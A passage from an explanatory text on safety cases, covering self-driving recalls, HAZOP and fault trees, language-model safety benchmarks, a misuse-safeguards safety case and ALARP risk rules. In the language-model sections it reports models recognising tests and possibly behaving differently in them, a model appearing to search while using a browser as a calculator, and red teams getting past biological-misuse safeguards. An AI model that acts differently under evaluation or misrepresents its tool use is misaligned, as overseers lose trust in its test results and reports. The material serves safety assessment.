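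In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if somebody notices and reports it. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally.

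Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 also concern specific situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In the other, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed that hazard.

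### Listing hazards in advance

Cruise and Waymo discovered these hazards on public roads. Safety engineers try to find hazards earlier, and one of their standard methods is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. A team of experts draws the system as a set of parts with data or materials flowing between them. For each flow, they go through a list of guide words, such as "no", "less", "part of", "early" and "late", and ask what would happen if the flow deviated in that way. They then record the possible causes, the hazards and the protections.

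Qi et al. and Dong et al. belong to the same project and use the same example, an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables and then parks in a docking cage. Its camera sends images to a neural network that detects objects, a planner uses the detections to choose a path, and a controller drives the thrusters. Dong et al. tested the vehicle in simulation.

Before looking for deviations, Dong and colleagues set out what a mission has to achieve. The vehicle must recognise every object it has to inspect, avoid collisions, stay a minimum distance from each object and dock safely. Priorities differ between stakeholders. The owner of a wind farm worries most about its cables, the inspection company also worries about its vehicle, and a regulator may care more about pollution.

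These are some of the entries that the two teams published:

| Data flow | Deviation | Possible cause | Hazard or consequence | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to classifier | No data | Sensor drops out briefly | Erratic path | Acoustic guidance; a route planned in advance; keeping the maximum safe distance |
| Camera to classifier | No data | Sensor fails permanently | Too little power | A monitor that checks for blank images |
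| Sensor data | Part of the data | Corrupted data | Erratic path | A camera that withstands the conditions |
| Object detection to path planning | Wrong value | Misclassification | Erratic path, unsafe distance, collision or failed inspection | Acoustic guidance; a minimum reliability for the classifier; keeping the maximum safe distance when uncertain |

Only the last of these rows concerns the classifier's accuracy, and two of its three protections would work without improving the classifier. Qi and colleagues think an erratic path may happen more often and deserve priority because it appears in several rows. They also apply the guide words to how developers build the classifier, because a person who mislabels training images can cause a misclassification months later.

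The same questions would have been useful for the taxis. Combining "early" with "move off" identifies the case where a car leaves before the school bus has pulled in its stop arm. A "wrong value" for the location of an impact identifies the case where a car pulls over after hitting someone head-on. Both are easy to find with hindsight. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash. Koopman replies that a driverless car will certainly encounter dangerous events it did not cause, and has to respond reasonably to the vast majority of them. Guide words help here because the team has to consider each deviation before anyone can dismiss it as unlikely.

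### From a misclassified pipe to a target for the classifier

A list of hazards doesn't show how likely each one is, so Dong and colleagues first link each cause to its consequence in a chain of events. For example, the underwater vehicle's classifier might mistake a pipe for the docking cage, the one object the vehicle is supposed to approach closely. The planner would then set a course towards the pipe, the controller would follow it, and the vehicle would come closer to the pipe than the minimum safe distance. If the classifier instead confused two kinds of gas container that required the same distance, the vehicle's path might not change.

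Engineers then combine the chains into a fault tree. The unwanted outcome, here the loss of a safe distance, is at the top, and gates connect it to the failures at the bottom that can lead to it. An "and" gate means that all the failures below it must happen, while an "or" gate means that any one is enough. Waymo's cars could pass a school bus because the software calculated that the cars were blocking it or because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. These two causes belong under an "or" gate, and correcting the first did not remove the second.

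Take an invented branch of the vehicle's fault tree with three failures under an "and" gate. The classifier makes a dangerous misclassification in 0.5 per cent of encounters with an object. The vehicle also has a sonar, which misses the object 2 per cent of the time. A human operator watches the mission and fails to stop the vehicle in time in half of the cases where both the classifier and the sonar have failed. If the three failures are independent, the chance of losing the safe distance in one encounter is

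0.005 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. A mission includes 200 encounters, so the chance of losing the safe distance at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)^200 ≈ 1%

The calculation also works in reverse. If the vehicle's owner will accept a 1 per cent chance per mission, the limit per encounter is about 0.00005, and the classifier may fail dangerously in up to 0.00005 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.5 per cent of encounters. This gives the developers a target based on the system and its protections instead of on a benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they had met it, they would need about 600 encounters without a dangerous misclassification.

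Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try several combinations before finding a practical one. The developers could retrain the classifier, but training operators might be cheaper for the owner. If operators failed in a quarter of cases instead of half, the classifier could fail twice as often without raising the total. If the classifier's true failure rate were four times the estimate, the chance of losing the safe distance would rise to about 4 per cent per mission.

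### When protections fail together

The calculation above assumes that the sonar is just as likely to work when the classifier has failed as at any other time. But suppose most misclassifications happen in murky water. Sonar usually copes better with murky water than a camera does, which is one reason to add it, but sediment and bubbles can scatter sound as well as light. If the sonar misses 40 per cent of the objects that the classifier gets wrong, the chance of losing the safe distance in one encounter is

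0.005 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.001

and the chance per mission is about 18 per cent instead of 1.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition defeats several protections at once, so engineers cannot simply multiply the protections' separate failure rates. Testing each part separately might not reveal the problem, because the classifier still fails in 0.5 per cent of encounters, and the sonar can still miss 2 per cent of all objects if it misses about 1.8 per cent of those the classifier gets right. Both parts would meet their specifications, but the risk would be eighteen times higher than the fault tree predicted.

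Murky water may also affect the operator, particularly one who watches through the same camera. The table shows how the result changes while the classifier's failure rate stays at 0.5 per cent:

| Sonar misses, when the classifier has failed | Operator fails, when both have failed | Chance of losing the safe distance per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 40% | 50% | 18% |
| 40% | 90% | 30% |
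| 100% | 50% | 39% |

To get back to 1 per cent in the second case, the developers would have to reduce dangerous misclassifications to 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000 encounters. To demonstrate that rate, they would need 12,000 encounters without a dangerous misclassification, instead of 600. They might do better to add a second sensor that fails under different conditions.

Even 18 per cent may be misleading, because murky water usually stays murky from one encounter to the next. Suppose one mission in ten takes place in murky water and all the misclassifications happen there. The classifier would then fail in 5 per cent of encounters on those missions, and the chance of losing the safe distance would be about 87 per cent on a murky mission and zero on a clear one. The average over all missions would be about 9 per cent. The owner could remove this risk by postponing missions when the water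 is murky, which would help more than slightly improving the classifier.

The failures in the Cruise crash also had a common cause. The woman's position close to the car disrupted the tracking, and the software that located the impact relied on the same tracking. That software therefore could not correct a tracking mistake, although the two might have looked like separate functions on a diagram.

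Fault trees can include common causes if somebody thinks of them. For example, an engineer can calculate the branch separately for clear and murky water, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Qi and colleagues also propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that connect them, to link causes in the development process with hazards in operation. Both methods require engineers to know how the protections perform together.

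### New measurements

Testing the classifier gives engineers only one of the numbers in the fault tree. They have to separately measure exposure, the performance of the sonar and the operator, and the severity of the outcome.

Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure could matter. Doubling the number of encounters in a mission from 200 to 400 would raise the risk from 1 to about 2 per cent. For a taxi company, total miles are a poor measure of exposure to a particular hazard. Better measures would be how many stopped school buses its cars meet, or how many people they knock down.

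The sonar's miss rate when the classifier fails is more useful than its average miss rate, but it is hard to estimate because those failures are rare. In 10,000 encounters there would be about 50 dangerous misclassifications. If the sonar missed one of those 50 objects, its estimated miss rate would be 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 11 per cent. The interval rules out a miss rate of 40 per cent, but not one of 10 per cent, which would raise the risk per mission to about 5 per cent. The engineers could get more data by testing the sonar in conditions that confuse the camera.

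Engineers have to test people under realistic conditions, including long periods when nothing happens, to measure how well they detect failures. An operator who expects a failure in the next five minutes will probably do better than one who has watched an uneventful mission all day. The operator also needs enough time, which Waymo's assistant in Michigan had and Cruise's remote staff did not. A safety case that relies on remote staff should state how often their answers are wrong and how often the car can wait for them.

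The invented fault tree does not include severity, because losing a safe distance is a hazard and not yet a harm. Suppose one such loss in ten leads to contact with a pipe, and one contact in a hundred causes a leak. A 1 per cent chance of losing the safe distance then means about one leak in 100,000 missions, while an 18 per cent chance means about one in 5,500. The consequences of a leak would depend on what the pipe carries and how quickly someone shuts it off. The owner needs this information to judge the risk, even though none of it concerns the classifier.

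### What the analysis leaves out

HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when a system deviates from its intended design, but the pull-over manoeuvre and the feature to avoid blocking buses were both part of that design. The team can partly solve this limitation by defining the intention for the whole vehicle instead of for each part. If the intention is that a car stays behind a school bus until the stop arm retracts, a car that moves off early has deviated from it, even if every component has followed its own specification. But someone still has to specify the right intention, and if the specification omits a situation, the analysis probably will too.

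Dong and colleagues develop their safety argument in detail only for classification. They leave localisation, detection timing and object tracking to future work, along with the parts of the vehicle that don't use machine learning. These omissions would be serious for a car. In the Cruise crash, the software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian for more than half a minute. Its main problems were that it lost track of her, located the impact on the wrong side and did not predict that the Nissan might hit her. A lower misclassification rate would not have corrected the last problem.

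The result also depends on the people who do the analysis. Dong and colleagues warn that analysts may lack engineering experience or data, and the chapter *Safety* adds that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards. The fault tree leaves out any hazard the team misses, so the calculated risk will be too low. Engineers therefore need to keep looking for new hazards after release and add them to the tree, including those that have not yet hurt anyone. Waymo found the first known case of its school-bus problem through its own monitoring, on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then drove on. There was no collision or citation, and the company did not decide on an urgent update until 30 October.

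## Can the same argument be made for a language model?

The pharmacy can write a short safety case for its leaflet summariser because the program does only one job, the leaflet holds the correct answer, and hardly anyone gains from making the program fail. Developers of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can't count on any of these conditions. These assistants run on language models, which are programs that generate text from patterns in large collections of writing.

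People use the same assistant to write software, read contracts and talk about suicide, so a developer cannot list its tasks in advance as engineers did for the underwater vehicle. Many requests have no single correct answer, which makes it hard to say what counts as a failure. Two therapists, for example, may disagree about the best reply to a distressed teenager. Some users look for failures on purpose and change their approach when a developer blocks it, so the operational profile depends partly on the safeguards. A language model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

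### What safety benchmarks leave out

Developers usually measure the safety of a language model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them:

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Use fixed, predefined data | 89% |
| Test only known risks, with prompts chosen in advance | 81% |
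| Score mainly or only by pass or fail | 79% |
| Use single prompts with no further conversation | 68% |
| Ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
| State their own blind spots | 34% |

Single prompts miss harms that build up over a long conversation, such as manipulation. Fixed data make it easy to compare two versions of a model, but the prompts stay the same when people start using the model differently. For a safety case, pass-or-fail scoring may be the most serious limit, because it ignores severity. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels. In the 174 benchmarks without levels, a crude joke and working instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

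The percentages are approximate. Yu and colleagues collected benchmarks until new ones revealed no new patterns, rather than drawing a random sample, and they describe their counts as indicative.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined benchmarks from the viewpoint of someone deciding whether to use a model. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead that person. For example, a developer may be able to rerun the test until the score looks good. All 26 popular benchmarks they scored carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions. The scores rest on expert judgement. When five of the researchers separately assessed one benchmark against 196 possible precautions, all five agreed on 117.

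Weighting benchmark results by real use, as with the sign reader in fog, can change which failures look most important. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 81 per cent of a benchmark's prompts about sexual content and 85 per cent of those about violence and extremism. In WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, 5.9 per cent of queries were about sexual content and 0.8 per cent were about violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues multiply each category's share of queries by the proportion of benchmark prompts that the model did not refuse. This gives about 1.2 per cent of all queries for sexual content and 0.12 per cent for violence and extremism, a tenfold difference despite the similar refusal rates. (The paper's main table lists some of these figures under the wrong category, but its appendix is correct.) The method assumes that real queries in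 a category are as harmful, and as hard to refuse, as the benchmark's prompts, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

### How well tests predict real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the difference between test results and real behaviour the "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, models retrained to sound warmer were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, found unsafe or ambiguous replies from models with strong benchmark scores.

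These studies show that benchmarks miss failures, but they don't show how often those failures occur in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast these rates at OpenAI before a new model was released. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

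The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. Where it could be compared with a benchmark built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92 per cent of the time and the benchmark 54 per cent. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast.

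A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories and worse in nine. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

Most of the largest errors occurred because the test environment differed from the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than one might expect, at least between successive versions of one product. But a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

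Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests, it identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the traditional tests and wrongly flagged 5.38 per cent of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily behave differently in it, but OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

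According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has begun to use the method alongside its other checks. The method makes the first step of a safety case, inferring a failure rate from test results, feasible for common failures in ordinary chat, but it helps much less with rare ones. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The main study also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not hold for them.

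### What would copyright failures cost?

Yu and colleagues get from a failure rate to harm by estimating what one kind of failure, replies that infringe copyright, might cost a company each year. The company's platform has 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.6 million | Assumed number of users and typical use | 3.6 million queries |
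| Relevant queries | 1% | Attempts to bypass safeguards in WildChat | 36,000 queries |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | Benchmark result for GPT-4 Turbo, an old model | 216 failures |
| Enforcement | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices | 0.43 cases |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | US damages awards, 2011–2020 | About $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers of ten and report about $10,000. Both figures are long-run averages. With 0.43 cases a year, the company would face no case in about two years out of three, and a typical case would cost more than twice the annual average.

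The weakest factor is the 1 per cent, which covers every query that matches a well-known pattern for getting round safeguards, whatever the user wanted. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many of those queries concern copyright. If one in fifty did, the estimate would fall below $300. But the 1 per cent leaves out people who simply ask for the text of a paywalled article, and including them could raise the estimate again.

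The enforcement rate is nearly as doubtful. It is 3,944 lawsuits a year divided by about two million takedown notices. Rights holders send notices about copies they have found, whereas only one person may see a chatbot's reply. A single lawsuit against an AI company could also cover thousands of works, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than 0.2 per cent.

The $31,591 loss per case is too low for estimating the expected loss. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award. The expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull upwards. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the annual liability is about $175,000.

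Yu and colleagues present the estimate as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Its main use is to show a company which numbers to collect. The company can count its own queries and sample them for copyright requests, which would replace the weakest factor with a measurement. It would still have to decide whose losses to count. The estimate covers only what the company might pay, so it leaves out the loss to a writer whose work appears in one of the 216 infringing replies unless somebody takes legal action.

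### Two chatbots with the same failure rate

Yu and colleagues also wrote a small benchmark of conversations in which US teenagers disclose mental-health problems. They weighted the problems by how common they are in a national survey and by a severity score. A language model then graded the chatbots' replies on five aspects of good counselling, such as whether a reply builds trust. For each chatbot,

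burden = monthly interactions × average of (severity × shortfall in quality)

For conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, they report:

| Model | Platform share | Replies below "Good" | Monthly interactions | Burden | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1 |

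GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard replies 12.5 per cent of the time, but ChatGPT's estimated burden is 14 times Claude's, mainly because ChatGPT has about 20 times as many teenage users. The gap in burden is smaller than the gap in users because Claude's weighted shortfall per interaction was about 1.4 times as large as ChatGPT's. The 12.5 per cent rate does not measure how far replies fell below the standard.

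A public health official with money to improve one chatbot would reasonably start with ChatGPT. The 14-fold difference is irrelevant to a parent choosing between ChatGPT and Claude, because a product's popularity does not by itself put a teenager at greater risk. By these figures, moving every ChatGPT user to Claude would raise the total burden by roughly 40 per cent.

None of the figures is solid enough for such a decision yet. Yu and colleagues assumed how often teenagers seek this kind of help, and the number of interactions for Gemini is about twice what its platform share implies. The grading model matched an expert's rating on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items. It mostly went wrong where the expert saw a meaning behind the literal words, which is worrying because teenagers may only hint at suicide. The burden is an index, not a count of people harmed, and it doesn't compare the chatbots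 with whatever help the teenagers would otherwise have found.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

That comparison is central to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and fixes weaknesses as they are discovered.

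The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past these safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team, acting as attackers, tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time and adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans.

An uplift model then converts time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) the distribution of how long novices persist. The expected annual damage is

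R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the second case contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which must be a mistake.) In the model, safeguards work only by slowing users down. If they double the time a novice needs, the novice achieves in 60 days what would have taken 30 days without them.

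With invented figures for 100 attempts a year, the calculation looks like this:

| Novices give up after | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 60 days | 15 | 0 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 120 days | 5 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.0005 | 0.0190 | 0.0035 |

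The assistant adds 0.0185 successful attacks a year without safeguards, or one every 54 years, and 0.003 with them, or one every 330 years or so. The developer multiplies this rate by the damage per attack and compares the result with a risk threshold, which is the acceptance criterion.

The five most persistent novices account for more than half of the remaining successes. If there were 15 of them instead of five, the added risk would double, but the red team's results would be the same. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how long dangerous people persist, which no test of the assistant can measure.

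Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. If someone published a method that defeated all of them (a common-cause failure), the added risk in the example would eventually rise sixfold, back to 0.0185. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In their simulation of such a collapse, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough.

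Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and it suits only attacks that take a long time to prepare. If a novice could cause great harm within days, the developer would react too late. They do not solve this problem.

### What supports each claim?

The full safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones. These are the most important:

| Claim | Assumption behind it | Support offered |
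|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along the route studied | The experts have not missed another route | Expert judgement of capability tests |
| The test requests are representative | Real attackers need the same kinds of help | Expert judgement |
| Red-team members are at least as able as attackers | Skill, pay and resources make them try as hard | Hiring for skill, large bonuses, no shares in the company |
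| Deployed safeguards are no weaker than those tested | The remaining differences do not help attackers | Only the timing of repairs differs |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | It has no reason or ability to mislead testers | Argument from what models could do in 2025 |
| The uplift model does not understate risk | Its simplifications err on the side of caution | Expert judgement |
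| The developer will act within a month | It notices the problem and keeps its promise | Company policy |

The argument depends heavily on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think all of them can be made cautious. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, but a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried.

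The claim about deployed safeguards is less cautious than it looks. In the test, the developer repairs a weakness after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, while in real use it waits the full 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, the tested safeguards would be stronger than the real ones and the test would understate the risk.

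### What later tests add

The UK government's AI Security Institute, where three of the safety case's six authors work, has since measured part of this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading models released six months apart. Expert testers took 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the other's. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested.

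Effort is therefore measurable, and developers can increase it a great deal. But seven hours is not much of a deterrent by itself. Clymer and colleagues count only projects of more than two weeks as attempts. Two weeks at eight hours a day is 112 hours, so seven more would add about 6 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts, but it did not measure how much longer. Bans and repairs would add more delay. Until someone measures these, the seven-hour figure supports the claim that skilled testers can estimate the effort conservatively, but it doesn't show that the effort is enough to stop novices.

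The results also make it harder to claim that a set of test requests is representative. The UK AI Security Institute found much weaker protection outside biological misuse, and even within one category, some models answered certain harmful requests directly. A developer whose test set missed those requests would overestimate its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

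The uplift model also needs an estimate of what novices could do without the assistant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for rarely including such a baseline. The UK AI Security Institute included one in a study in which people without scientific training wrote plans for a laboratory procedure with viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people with access to leading models as for people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 34 per cent of the other group would have. This is direct evidence that models can help novices with one stage of an attempt, but it doesn't show how many could carry out the plan, let alone cause large-scale harm.

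A developer must combine several kinds of test to fill in the model, because each assumes a different attacker. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains, automated tests are easy to repeat but do not capture the back-and-forth of real misuse, while red teams simulate an expert adversary. Trials that compare people with and without access to a language model come closest to measuring uplift, provided the participants resemble the people the developer is worried about.

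The claim that models behave the same way in tests as in real use has become harder to defend since 2025. Williams and colleagues found that a model could recognise nearly all traditional tests as tests, though they did not study red-team attacks on safeguards. If a model refused more often in tests than in real use, its safeguards would look stronger than they are. Separate filters and account bans would be less affected, so a developer could strengthen the safety case by measuring how well they work when the model does not refuse.

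The safety case does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work. Users can run such a model on their own computers and switch off the filters. The developer cannot ban these users, repair the copies they already have or restrict access within a month.

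## How much remaining risk is acceptable?

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' misuse case estimates that its safeguarded assistant adds about one successful attack every 330 years. Even if the developer trusts that estimate, it still has to decide whether such attacks are rare enough to release the assistant. More red-teaming could make the estimate more precise, but it would not show how much risk other people should have to accept. That is a value judgement, and regulators and industries have adopted several different rules for making it.

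### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to protect people from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk that meets this test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traces the test to a court judgment. The owner of a workplace has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop reducing the risk only when that burden is in "gross disproportion" to it.

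A risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high. A program that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a sensible price, but a car that relied on it would regularly drive into junctions without stopping. Regulators therefore add an upper limit. In 1986 the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which HSE (1988) did. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

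To compare costs with lives, the regulator puts a price on harm. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values each death prevented at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and twice that for deaths from cancer. The operator divides the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it prevents. If the result is higher than a "disproportion factor", the operator can leave the measure out. HSE has no formula for this factor, but its nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

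The checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Over that time, the expected cost of the deaths and injuries is about £9,300. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times that amount to eliminate the risk, the limit would be about £93,000. If an explosion were actually ten times as likely, the limit would be £930,000. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe directly, which is one reason HSE does not accept such a calculation as sufficient on its own. An operator also cannot use one to avoid established good practice or a legal duty, or to justify an intolerable risk.

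The "gross disproportion" test is disputed. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the court in Quantum v Baker called it an "unjustified gloss" on the law. A UK government taskforce wants to replace it with a proportionality test. The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* also argues that the government, not individual regulators, should define tolerable risk. In March 2026 the government agreed that the nuclear industry had become too cautious. One of its examples was a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in law by the end of 2026, after an expert panel had reviewed how the industry decides what risk is tolerable.

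### Comparisons and caps

A rule from French railway engineering, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces. The rule avoids putting a price on life, but it allows a higher risk in one place if the risk falls at least as much somewhere else, so some people may end up less safe. It also needs a comparable system, which many new uses of AI do not have. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing a machine-learning system either with one that doesn't use AI or with human performance.

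US law has had a related rule for medical devices since 1976. The maker of a new device can often bring it to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This saves time and money, because the older device's record supports the new one. But small differences can accumulate. If each new device were 5 per cent riskier than the one before, and regulators treated that as equivalent, the tenth successor would be 63 per cent riskier than the original.

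German railway engineers tied the limit to natural mortality. Their rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the age group least likely to die, older children, and puts their yearly risk of death at 2 in 10,000. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person. The cap is the same for every technology and does not depend on how dangerous the previous system was. But it applies to each system separately, so twenty systems at the cap would double a child's risk of death. It also gives a company no reason to fit a cheap safety device once the system is below the cap.

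### Two fleets in one town

These rules can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose the carmaker wants to run 1,000 driverless taxis in a British town of 200,000 people, and its engineers expect the taxis to cause three deaths over ten years and 500 million miles. Human drivers would cause five over the same distance. The French rule would allow the taxis because they are safer than the human drivers they replace.

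The engineers also know that a thermal camera would help the taxis detect pedestrians in the dark. It costs £2,000 per car, or £2 million for the fleet, and would prevent one of the three deaths. In 2003 prices, and ignoring injuries, the ratio of cost to benefit is

£2,000,000 ÷ £1,336,800 ≈ 1.5

The risk to an average resident is 1.5 in a million a year, well below the nuclear industry's upper limit but above the level it treats as broadly acceptable. With the factor of 2 for low public risks, the camera is reasonably practicable, so the carmaker would have to fit it. Without it, the fleet would fail the ALARP test, even though it would save two lives compared with human drivers.

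Suppose a rival company offers a fleet that would cause six deaths, and its cheapest remaining improvement would cost £40 million for each death prevented. That is 30 times the value of the benefit, so the company could leave the improvement out.

| | The carmaker's fleet | The rival's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in ten years | 3 | 6 |
| Deaths with human drivers | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of preventing one more death | £2 million | £40 million |
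| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails without the camera | Passes, if it follows good practice |
| At least as safe as human drivers | Passes | Fails |
| Below the natural-mortality cap | Passes | Passes |

A regulator could reasonably require fleets to meet both of the first two rules. The rival's fleet would fail the comparison and stay off the road, and the carmaker would have to add cameras to its fleet to pass the ALARP test.

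Even the calculation for the camera depends on the disproportion factor and the estimate of deaths prevented. If a court replaced gross disproportion with a factor of 1, the carmaker could omit the camera. It could also do so if the engineers' best estimate were a third of a death prevented, which would make the ratio 4.5. But HSE warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that is not a compelling reason to omit a measure.

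### Better than which driver?

The carmaker's fleet would cause 40 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Pedestrians might still object, given who would die:

| Expected deaths in ten years | Human drivers | Taxis without the camera | Taxis with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cyclists | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

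Without the camera, the fleet makes travelling by car much safer but doubles pedestrian deaths. A company that published only the total number of deaths could truthfully say that its cars were safer than human drivers.

The result also depends on which human drivers the company compares the fleet with. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 5 per cent of the miles in the town and cause half of the five deaths. The other drivers cause 2.5 deaths in 475 million miles, or about 2.6 in 500 million. The fleet without the camera, with three deaths, is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober and alert one. The fleet with the camera is safer than both.

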